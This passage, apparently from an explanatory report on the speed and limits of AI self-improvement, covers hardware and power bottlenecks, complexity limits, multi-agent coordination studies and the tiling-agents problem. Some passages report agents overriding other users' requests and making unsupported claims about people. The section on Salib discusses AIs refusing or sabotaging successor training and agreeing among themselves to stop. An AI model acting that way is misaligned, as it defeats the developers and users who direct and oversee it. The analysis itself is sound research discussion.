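where k is the rate far below the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling. If K is a billion times the starting level, capability can therefore grow ten-millionfold before anyone could easily detect the slowdown.

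If capability doubled every month, growth would end after about 20 months with a ceiling a million times above the start, or after about seven years with a ceiling 10²⁵ times above it. The first year would look much the same in both cases. Even the lowest limit on software in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a millionfold improvement, would allow an explosion.

A shortage of power can slow growth from the first month. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average. If AI's power use doubled every month, it would exceed that within seven months.

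Actual growth is much slower than that. Epoch AI finds that since 2024, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months and its computing capacity every seven. That means 2.3 times the power and 3.3 times the computing each year. A 40% yearly improvement in chip efficiency would produce about that difference.

Sites under construction suggest that growth in data centres' power may slow. Epoch AI expects the largest of them, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, to have 2,263 megawatts for its computers by mid-2028, little more than twice today's record. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and that only half of those built will reach their planned capacity. Overall, it expects AI and other users to draw only about a quarter of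 the planned power.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, is more optimistic and thinks American power supply will probably keep up with demand. On current trends, AI data centres in the United States could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, almost as much as the country's industry used on average in 2025. But electricity is cheap compared with chips, so AI companies can afford new supply. For example, xAI used gas turbines to get power quickly at its Colossus data centre. And if data centres partly shut down when demand peaks, cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, the grid could free up 76 gigawatts.

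The size of a single power plant need not limit training either. Ostrovsky says training one leading model could take 10 gigawatts by 2030, while the largest American plant can generate about 7. But companies could spread the training over many sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run at a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

Optimists and pessimists are both discussing growth over years. Power companies might double AI's supply every year, but nothing suggests they could double it every month. Chips are in a similar position. Epoch AI estimates that customers had received AI chips equal to about 15 million H100s by late 2025. If an AI researcher as good as a person needed ten H100s, the world could have run 1.5 million such researchers. A year later, with supply growing 3.3-fold a year, it could run about five million.

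Burtsev illustrates how such a shortage could delay a takeoff. In one scenario, superintelligence takes 100 times as much effective compute as human-level AI, and the transition would last about 12 years if software were the only limit. If the available hardware starts at eight times what human-level AI needs and its effective capacity grows by 28% a year, it stays ahead of the software. If it starts at only twice what is needed, the transition takes about 16 years. If it starts at three quarters, even human-level AI arrives late. But 28% is slow by recent standards. If capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, hardware that started at twice what is needed would be ready for superintelligence in a little over three years.

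A shortage of hardware can also set a minimum generation time. Suppose each new model needs m times as much compute as the last one, after allowing for better algorithms. If supply grows 3.3-fold a year, then over the long run a round must take at least

ln(m) / ln(3.3) years.

That is about a month if m is 1.1, seven months if m is 2, and almost two years if m is 10. If better algorithms reduce the need for compute as fast as larger models increase it, m is 1 and the shortage sets no minimum.

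A company could go below this minimum for a while by moving chips from its customers to its own research. If research had been using a quarter of its chips, moving the rest would quadruple research compute almost overnight, enough for two quick rounds when m is 2. But the company would lose the income from those customers, which it would need to buy more chips.

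## Which problems stay intractable for any AI

Some problems have no general method of solution on any computer, and others need so many steps that no realistic supply of chips would be enough. An AI that improves itself faces these limits just as people do. But other problems have seemed hard only because nobody had thought of a good method, and in 2026 AI systems showed that researchers had been wrong about several of these. Only a proof can show that a limit is permanent, and many proofs rule out less than they seem to.

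### Limits with a proof

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. D would loop forever if H predicted that it would stop, and stop if H predicted that it would run forever. H would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call the question of whether a program will stop the halting problem, and they describe it as undecidable.

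The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. It is easy to see that a program counting down from ten will stop. It is much harder to show that a program will never stop if it tries one set of whole numbers after another, looking for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that. A more capable AI could settle more such cases, but it still wouldn't have a method that settles them all.

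Real computers have limited memory, so whether a program running on one will ever halt is decidable in principle. A machine with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without outside input, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no one could run the machine for that many steps.

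A lower bound is a proof that a task takes at least a certain number of steps. Suppose someone has to sort five parcels by weight with a balance that compares two at a time. There are 120 possible orders. Each weighing has two outcomes, so six weighings can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 orders, and even a perfect sorter sometimes needs a seventh. This bound applies only to sorting by pairwise comparison. With a scale that shows grams, the sorter could weigh each parcel once and put it on a shelf numbered by weight.

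Most lower bounds describe the worst case as a problem grows. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board takes time that grows exponentially with n. No program can avoid this, however capable its author. But the proof doesn't apply to the ordinary board, where n is always 8. Chess programs also beat every human without playing perfectly.

### Problems that may only look hard

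For many famous problems, nobody has proved whether a fast method exists. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of someone at Facebook trying to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, since it has only 44,850 pairs of people. But three billion users form more than 10²²²⁸ groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

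Tens of thousands of other problems, including finding the shortest tour of a list of cities, are equivalent to this one in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. A method is fast in this sense if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check.

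P versus NP is the question of whether such a fast method exists. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow ranked it as the biggest open problem in mathematics and told readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. So NP-hardness doesn't yet rule out a fast method. If P ≠ NP, as most experts believe, no fast method can be right in every case, but methods that are fast in most cases, or nearly right in all of them, could still exist.

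An example of the problem called 3-SAT is a host choosing among n possible guests under many rules, such as "invite Ann, or leave out Bob, or invite Cleo". The guest list must satisfy at least one of the three options in every rule, and there are 2ⁿ possible lists. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds that the worst-case time grows exponentially with n for any method. If so, a better method might take 1.1ⁿ steps instead of 1.3ⁿ, but the base could never come arbitrarily close to 1. ETH is a conjecture, and another widely held belief about these problems has already turned out to be false.

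Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) with an algorithm that, on large enough inputs, runs faster than 1.1ⁿ, 1.01ⁿ or any other exponential. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm in October without human input, and an OpenAI model independently reached a similar result. Researchers had derived many lower bounds for other problems by assuming ETH or a stronger version of it, and those bounds have now lost their support.

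The practical effect is much smaller. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store.

Cryptography also relies on unproved beliefs about hardness, and a mistaken belief there can matter immediately. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic described an attack on HAWK that its Claude Mythos Preview model found while working with one researcher. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

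The attack effectively halves a key's strength in bits, so a key that used to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would now take about 2⁶⁴. A million machines that each performed a billion steps a second would need about five hours instead of ten million billion years. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. No one had proved that HAWK was hard to break, and no one has proved this of any digital signature scheme, because such a proof would also prove that P ≠ NP.

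### Limits that AI has proved

AI systems have also proved limits that will apply to all their successors. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow considered the result the year's most important in the field so far (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. Each way of picking one number from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. Gil's *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (2026) uses the grid with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. It has six such products, which add up to 450. The determinant uses the same six products but subtracts three of them, which gives 0.

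Those minus signs allow shortcuts. A computer can find the determinant of a 20-by-20 grid in a few thousand steps, although the determinant is a sum of more than 10¹⁸ products. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. For an n-by-n grid, the number of operations must grow faster than any fixed power of n.

How much faster is unclear. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives Anthropic's lower bound, which is equivalent to

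2^(c · (log₂ n)^(4/3))

for some constant c. If c were 1, a 1,000-by-1,000 grid would need at least about three million operations. The best known methods take roughly 2ⁿ, which is more than 10³⁰⁰, so an AI could still find enormously better methods without breaking the limit.

An AI could also get around the limit, as the parcel sorter did with a better scale. Gil points out that a program can work on the individual bits of numbers as well as add and multiply, and that P could equal NP only if such a trick worked for the permanent. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when ETH was disproved, and raised it only to 96% after the new proofs.

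An AI may not need the exact answer. If a grid of 0s and 1s records which workers can do which jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to assign the workers to jobs they can do. Computer scientists have known a fast way to estimate that number since the early 2000s.

Approximation also has limits. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture. For many problems, this makes it NP-hard to improve even slightly on the best known approximations. One such problem is dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are on opposite teams. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the largest possible number of such pairs. If P ≠ NP, no AI can have a fast method that guarantees noticeably more, though an AI may do better on most groups.

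A quantum computer can answer some questions while reading far less of the input than an ordinary computer would. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), shows that this advantage is modest on most inputs for yes-or-no questions about random data. The paper describes how PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, settled the question, which dates from the late 2000s.

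The argument uses the fact that if a quantum computer reads its input T times, its chance of answering yes is given by a polynomial of degree at most 2T. The new theorem guarantees that unless this chance is nearly constant, at least one bit of the input has a substantial influence on it. An ordinary computer can identify that bit, read it and repeat the process until the remaining bits hardly matter. The number of reads it needs grows only as a fixed power of T.

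An AI that builds much better quantum computers will still face this limit. But the limit is narrow, as Aaronson stresses in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). It doesn't affect the simulation of molecules or the quantum method for factoring large numbers, which exploits a repeating pattern. Even on random data, quantum computers can have an exponential advantage when the task is to find something instead of answering a yes-or-no question.

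### Faster methods that reach a floor

Sometimes a better method closes the gap between what people can do and what is possible. Suppose an engineer wants to connect a set of towns by cable at the lowest total cost and knows the price of every possible link. For decades, the best method that didn't rely on random choices took slightly more than a fixed number of steps per link. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one whose number of steps grows in proportion to the number of links. According to Aaronson, they credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

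No successor can improve on that by more than a constant factor, because every method has to read every price, since any link it skipped might be the cheapest. People had already come very close to this limit. The older method exceeded proportional growth by a factor of about 4 or less for any network that could exist.

Multiplying grids of numbers, which takes up most of the computing in AI training, has more room for improvement. For two 10,000-by-10,000 grids, the school method needs 10¹² multiplications. Another result in OpenAI's October collection lowers the growth in steps for n-by-n grids from about n^2.37 to n^2.25, or 10⁹ steps in this example, ignoring constant factors. No method can take fewer than 10⁸ steps, because the answer contains that many numbers. So far, though, methods with exponents this low have had such large constant factors that they would help only with grids too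 big to store.

### Forecasts

Chaotic systems limit prediction in a different way, because small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, then

extra days of forecast = 2 · log₂(improvement in measurement)

If atmospheric measurements become a thousand times more accurate, their errors can double about ten more times before they are as large as the original errors. This extends a weather forecast by about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds another 20. Forecasting a whole extra year ahead would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate, and the atmosphere contains only about 10⁴⁴ molecules.

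Real weather may be even harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. If so, each further improvement in measurement detail would lengthen the forecast by less than the last, and no amount of measurement would extend a detailed forecast beyond a few weeks.

An AI could still improve any forecast that hasn't reached these limits. It could also rely on short-range forecasts if it reacted quickly to changes. These limits matter most for plans that nobody can change once they begin.

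### Opponents of equal power

An AI's rivals may be harder to predict than the weather, because they can try to be unpredictable. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player were a program that could always predict the other's choice before making its own. The first would copy the second, and the second would do the opposite of the first, but the coins can't both match and differ. At least one program must therefore sometimes fail to predict the other, for much the same reason that a program H, meant to predict whether any program halts, fails on a program D built to do the opposite of what H predicts.

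A player with far more computing power could escape this if it knew its opponent's program. It could run the whole program, see the result and respond. Against an equally powerful opponent, it wouldn't have time to do that, especially if the opponent was trying to simulate it too. Faster chips for both sides don't help, because each then has more computation to predict.

Randomness can protect even a much weaker player. If one side secretly tosses a fair coin and the other has to guess the result, the guesser wins half the time, however intelligent it is. In more complicated games, a player has to work out how often to choose each option, and a weaker player may get this wrong.

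Most contests also don't require exact simulation. People predict one another fairly well from habits and interests, and an AI could do the same with an equally capable rival. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses don't need to predict each other at all. But where surprise gives an advantage, an AI will remain uncertain about its rivals for as long as they keep pace with it. Self-improvement would remove that uncertainty only if the AI got far ahead, and even then it couldn't predict a rival that chose its moves by flipping a coin.

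### Do these limits cap a takeoff?

Marcus Hutter, who studies mathematical theories of intelligence, suggested in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that intelligence itself may have a maximum. He and Shane Legg had earlier defined an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its scores in every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) · V

V is the agent's score in one environment, between 0 and 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments get more weight. The weights add up to at most 1, so an agent's intelligence can't exceed 1. A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible value, but no computer can run it exactly, partly because of the halting problem. Hutter also distinguished an explosion in intelligence from one in speed, since a mind that merely runs faster may not make better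 decisions.

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy surveyed the limits on computation that might restrict self-improvement. They include physical limits on energy and speed, as well as undecidability, which rules out any general method for proving that a rewritten program will behave as intended.

Even where such limits don't stop progress, they can greatly reduce what an AI gains from a huge increase in computing power. The table shows the gains from a thousandfold increase.

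| Task | Steps needed | Gain from a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a list | n | A list 1,000 times as long |
| Multiplying grids by the school method | n³ | Grids 10 times as wide |
| Trying every guest list | 2ⁿ | About 10 more guests |
| Trying every sequence of chess moves | 30ⁿ | About 2 more moves, one by each player |

In the last two rows, doubling computing power every month brings only linear progress. If all AI research were like this, the explosion would hardly show in its results.

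The writer Gwern Branwen rejects such arguments in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, saying they ignore constant factors, the extra resources an AI could acquire and the large rewards that a small advantage can bring. Every limit in the table also applies to humans, so none shows how much better a machine could be. Hutter's maximum doesn't show this either, because nobody knows how close humans are to it.

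Worst cases may also be rare. Finding the shortest tour of a list of cities is NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers announced an exact solution for 85,900 points on a computer chip. Of the five kinds of software that Erdil and colleagues studied, programs for logic puzzles like 3-SAT had the highest estimated returns to research. Engineers seldom meet the worst cases, and they can usually accept a tour that is 1% longer than the shortest.

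This reply is weaker when someone deliberately picks hard cases. Cryptographers do this whenever they generate a key, and an AI's rivals could protect their plans the same way. HAWK shows that such protection can fail, but a more capable AI can also design and test better schemes for its own side.

How far an AI could surpass people also depends on what it has to learn by experiment. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a series of tests. With probability β, a researcher picks the most useful hypothesis available, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

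β + (1 − β) · r

A perfect researcher has a β of 1. If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, it makes progress about five times as fast as a researcher whose β is 0.1. Intelligence helps more when useful hypotheses are rarer, because there are more bad ideas to avoid, but the perfect researcher is never more than ten times as fast as the other. In Luuk's simulations, even the perfect researcher needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in the physical world, and 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster.

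The cap is ten because the weaker researcher is given a β of 0.1. With a β of 0.001, it would be a thousand, and nobody has measured β for human scientists. In the model, both researchers also choose from the same list of hypotheses and wait equally long for each test. A cleverer researcher might think of hypotheses that aren't on the list, or design one test that settles several at once. Luuk's argument that someone still has to run the tests is stronger.

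Hard problems are less of an obstacle when answers are easy to check, because an AI can make many guesses and keep the ones that work. Chen and colleagues rank the ways of checking an AI's work from formal proof checkers, the most reliable, down to the AI's own assessment. In the research they surveyed, self-improvement worked best where the checks were strongest. The mathematical results of 2026 fit this pattern, since a computer can check a finished proof in the language Lean. A business strategy or a theory about society has no such checker, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence of what AI could do there.

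### The best program for a given machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that takes these limits into account in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Perfect rationality would require the best action at every moment, however long it took to work out. They asked instead which program achieves the best results on a particular machine in a particular environment:

best program = the program p, among all that machine M can run, with the highest V(p, M, E)

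An agent is "bounded optimal" if its program p maximizes V, the average value of what happens when machine M runs p in environment E. Like Simon's bounded rationality, bounded optimality assumes limited computing power, but it judges the whole program instead of each decision.

Russell and Subramanian gave the example of a machine that sorts mail. Suppose a letter arrives every second. One program reads an address in half a second and gets 95% right. A more careful program gets 99% right but takes two seconds, so it misses every other letter and sorts only 49.5% correctly. If no other program is available, the quick one is best, though it still missorts one letter in twenty. Chips four times as fast would let the careful program keep up and cut the errors to one in a hundred.

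A self-improving AI on fixed hardware could therefore reach a point where it still made mistakes but no change to its software would help. Further progress would need better hardware or an easier environment. No one knows how far today's programs are from that point, which is why Davidson and Houlden had to assume such a wide range for the limits of software.

Because exact bounded optimality is demanding, Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser version. A program meets it if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor would let it do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine, however complex the environment becomes. The definition ignores constant factors, as complexity theory usually does. But these factors matter to an AI company, since a program that needs ten times as many chips as the best one may be too expensive to run.

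Finding the best program is a hard problem too. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so a best one must exist. But even 1,000 bits of memory allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, and testing each one would take longer than the universe has existed. An AI looking for a better version of itself has to guess where improvements might lie, test a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and stop when the likely improvement no longer justifies the computing time.

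## Whether copies and successors of an AI work together better than people do

A company can divide the search for a better AI among thousands of copies of its best model. People who divide up work lose part of the gain to meetings, duplicated work, and disputes over money and credit. Copies of one model don't compete for promotion, and each starts with everything the model learned in training. But they still have to share what they have found since then.

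### The cost of keeping in touch

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Newcomers need training, and everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. The number of pairs in a team of n people is

n(n − 1) / 2

which is 10 for a team of five, 1,225 for a team of fifty and 499,500 for a team of a thousand.

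Suppose keeping up with each colleague takes 1% of a worker's time. Total output is highest with about 50 workers, who together achieve what 25 could if they never had to talk. A team of 101 would have no time left for work. If copies of an AI needed only a tenth as much time per colleague, the best team would have about 500 members and do the work of 250. Faster communication allows a much larger team, but adding members beyond some size still reduces output.

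Large organisations avoid most of the possible links between workers. A manager with 999 subordinates needs only 999 links, though someone then has to read 999 reports. A shared database needs even less conversation, but each worker has to find the relevant entries. AI teams can use both methods and, unlike human teams, can also copy an agent halfway through a job, so that ten agents continue with everything the first one knew. Combining their work afterwards is harder, because each has since learned different things.

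### Copies with the same blind spots

A group can be more reliable than its members if they make different mistakes. If each agent answers 70% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five agents is right about 84% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven is right about 92% of the time.

Suppose the agents are copies that all fail on the same fifth of the questions because of a gap in their training. On the other questions, each is right 87.5% of the time, so each still scores 70% overall. Five copies get about 79% right, and adding more copies can't raise the score above 80%.

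A similar limit applies when agents estimate a quantity and take the average. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is c, then n agents are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) · c)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent estimates, and a million copies are worth five.

Human experts also share errors because they read the same textbooks. But they have had different teachers and careers, whereas copies differ only in their instructions, what they have seen since they started, and the randomness of their answers. Copies may also choose the same experiment when trying different ones would be better, which would lower λ, the exponent that accounts for duplicated work in Jones's equation.

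Similarity can help when agents only need to agree. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents chose between two meaningless options and converged on one, although nobody had told them to agree or rewarded them for it. This convergence is useful for settling on a file format, but dangerous if the agents are supposed to check one another.

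### Controlled tests of agent teams

The most systematic comparison so far of AI agents working alone and in teams is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, with teams of up to four agents. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers together. In others, they reported to a coordinator, debated as equals, or did both. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total computing budget.

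| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on websites | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

On average across all tasks and kinds of team, working together made almost no difference. It helped a great deal in financial analysis, where one agent could read a company's filings while others looked at regulation and operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could build a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although both tasks were trivial, and the agents then had to discuss the results.

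Kim and colleagues' most robust result was that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks by itself. If this still holds as models improve, teams will lose their advantage on any fixed set of tasks, though developers will presumably move them on to harder ones.

Communication grew quickly with team size. The number of turns, T, that a team of n agents took roughly followed

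T = 2.72 · (n + 0.5)^1.724

which implies about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with about 7 for one. But the formula comes from only a few averages over different kinds of team. Three agents took about 11 turns when they worked separately and 26 when they debated, so how a team is organised matters as well as its size.

Teams whose members checked one another's work made 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose members worked separately made about 5% more. Kim and colleagues also report that separate work amplified errors 17-fold, but this figure measures the extra computation that coordination failures cause. Teams failed tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

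Mixing different models in a team gave little benefit, even though they might be expected to have different blind spots. In one set of tests, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher. The weaker members apparently lowered scores by about as much as the variety raised them, or more.

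These experiments were small. Each attempt used about 4,800 tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write, so four agents had about 1,200 each. Dividing a fixed budget is the right test for a company with a fixed number of chips, but such a company would give a serious research problem far more than 4,800 tokens. The software and command-line tests also had only 20 problems each, so each score on them is uncertain by about 20 points either way.

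A newer study of agents that build web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, total token use rose faster than the number of agents.

### Copies with different employers

Copies of one model can also have conflicting aims, because their instructions may come from different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups of users who shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. It tested leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four such settings, and in all four the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

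Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew. A designated leader and clear priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. Group orders went better when agents had to read their messages before ordering.

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools that take a request and return a result, but they do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. An AI company's research agents would all work for the same company, which should remove many conflicts between their goals. But if each is told to make its own project succeed, they could still compete for chips much as human teams do.

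### A very large proof

Much larger teams of AI agents have succeeded in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

Martin (2026) explains in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The solution was a platform called Prove2Me, which mapped how each statement depended on smaller ones and let agents look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so agents did not interfere with one another's work.

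Anthropic later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents running an early version of a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. One agent led and 999 helped, using an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as before, and produced a proof a seventh as long.

The second run was about nine times as fast as the first, which had used dozens of agents. If "dozens" meant fifty, the second run had twenty times as many agents. This comparison is only suggestive, because the second team also had a better model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Still, the second run shows that a thousand copies can finish a long project together without a person directing them.

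A proof like this is unusually easy to divide among agents. Once Lean has accepted a theorem, any agent can use it without reading the proof or trusting whoever wrote it. If a thousand copies all make the same mistake, they lose time, but the mistake doesn't get into the proof. The agents also had a human argument to follow. In the Xena blog post *FLT* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes that Anthropic's proof follows a 1995 account of the original argument rather than the more modern route he had been formalising.

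AI research rarely has either advantage. Two training methods that each help alone may not help together, and finding out takes an experiment. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Naam (2026) argues that extra agents mostly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may stop, though he grants that the data are still thin. A possible counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents. It is hard to tell how much the swarm contributed without a comparison run by one agent or a small team.

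### Why an AI might not want a successor

Copies of an AI start with the same goals, but a more capable successor may have different ones. Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that this gives an AI a reason not to build a successor, because it should worry, as people do, that it cannot give a more capable AI the right goals.

He imagines an AI whose training rewarded it for making paper clips. If it gives a successor the same goal, and each wants to make the clips itself, it has created a stronger rival for the world's metal. Even an exact copy could become a rival.

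Suppose instead that both AIs receive credit for every clip, whoever makes it. Training still may not produce the intended goal. The first AI may have learned to value bending metal because bending earned it rewards. Its successor might find that casting clips is faster and learn to value casting, which would be a waste of metal by the first AI's standards.

Experiments have produced this kind of error. Salib cites an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with more keys than it needed, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, apparently because it had learned to value the keys themselves.

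Salib expects AI systems to recognise the danger of building better systems before they are able to build them, and to be able to build them before they can control the new systems' goals. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the intended goals. He therefore predicts that progress would pause at roughly human level, at least if the AI systems could decide. If alignment were easy, an AI would have no reason to wait, but people would probably have solved it too.

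Developers currently decide when to train a new model, and current models help when asked. This doesn't refute Salib, because today's models may lack strong goals of their own to protect. But it means the reluctance he predicts can slow AI progress only if AI systems gain the power to refuse or sabotage the work.

Competition could also force a reluctant AI to build a successor. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 1 unit of what it wants without a successor, 3 units with a successor that shares its goals, and nothing with one that doesn't. It should build a successor only if the chance of shared goals is above one in three. Now suppose that if it waits, there is a 70% chance that a rival will build one first and leave it with nothing. Waiting is then worth only 0.3 units, so the AI should build a successor if the chance of shared goals is above one in ten.

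Salib thinks AI systems might avoid such a race by agreeing to stop. There may be only a few of them at first, and they might reveal their plans by showing one another their code. He admits that plans may be hard to read from code. But if the systems could read one another's goals well enough to rely on such an agreement, they could probably check a successor's goals too, and they would have less reason to stop.

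Another reply is that an AI could change itself gradually and test each change. Salib answers that an AI whose goals had shifted would want to keep the new ones. Small steps don't help much if the tests miss some changes in its goals. If each step has a 99.9% chance of preserving the AI's goals, the chance that they survive a thousand steps is about 37%. An AI could guard against this by having a saved copy of its original self approve each change. The copy would then face the same problem people have with AI, because it would have to judge an increasingly capable version of itself.

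Some improvements hardly affect an AI's goals. A faster way to multiply matrices lets the same model run with less computing time and almost the same outputs. Salib accepts that better hardware would be a fairly low-risk kind of self-improvement, though he thinks running much faster might eventually change an AI's priorities. An AI that avoided new training runs could still accept many of the efficiency gains in Jones's equation.

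*Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues the opposite, that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Both views could be right about different systems. If most AI systems held back from improving themselves to protect their goals, and a few did not care whether their goals survived, those few would improve first.

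### Trusting a successor with the same logic

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an AI that would build a successor only if it had a mathematical proof that the successor was safe. They wanted an agent that would approve a successor of the same kind, which would approve another, like identical tiles covering a floor.

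Their agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some system of logic T, that the action serves its goal. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, since a cleverer successor will think of actions that it can't foresee. So it needs a general argument:

1. The successor will act only if T proves that the action is good.
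2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be good.

The agent cannot prove step 2. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T also proves X. If T could prove that conditional for every statement X, it could prove it for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1. A system that proves false statements is useless as a guide to action, and a sound T, which proves only true ones, can't prove the conditional for every X.

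This limit is separate from undecidability, because the agent may know exactly how its successor works and still be unable to prove that the successor's logic is reliable.

An agent can use a stronger logic to justify trusting a weaker one. It could therefore start with a logic of strength 100 and build a successor with strength 99, which could build one with strength 98. After a hundred generations, the last agent could not approve any successor that reasons this way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a process that could continue indefinitely without each generation relying on a weaker logic than the one before.

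They found technical ways to avoid the obstacle. One, by Benja Fallenstein, replaces the fixed number with an unspecified one, so every generation can use the same written axioms. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved, especially for agents that reason with probabilities.

Later work dropped the requirement of certainty. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. The procedure comes to rely on its own future probabilities, in a precise sense, without having to prove that its reasoning is always right. It is far too slow to be practical, but it shows that a reasoner can have good grounds to trust itself.

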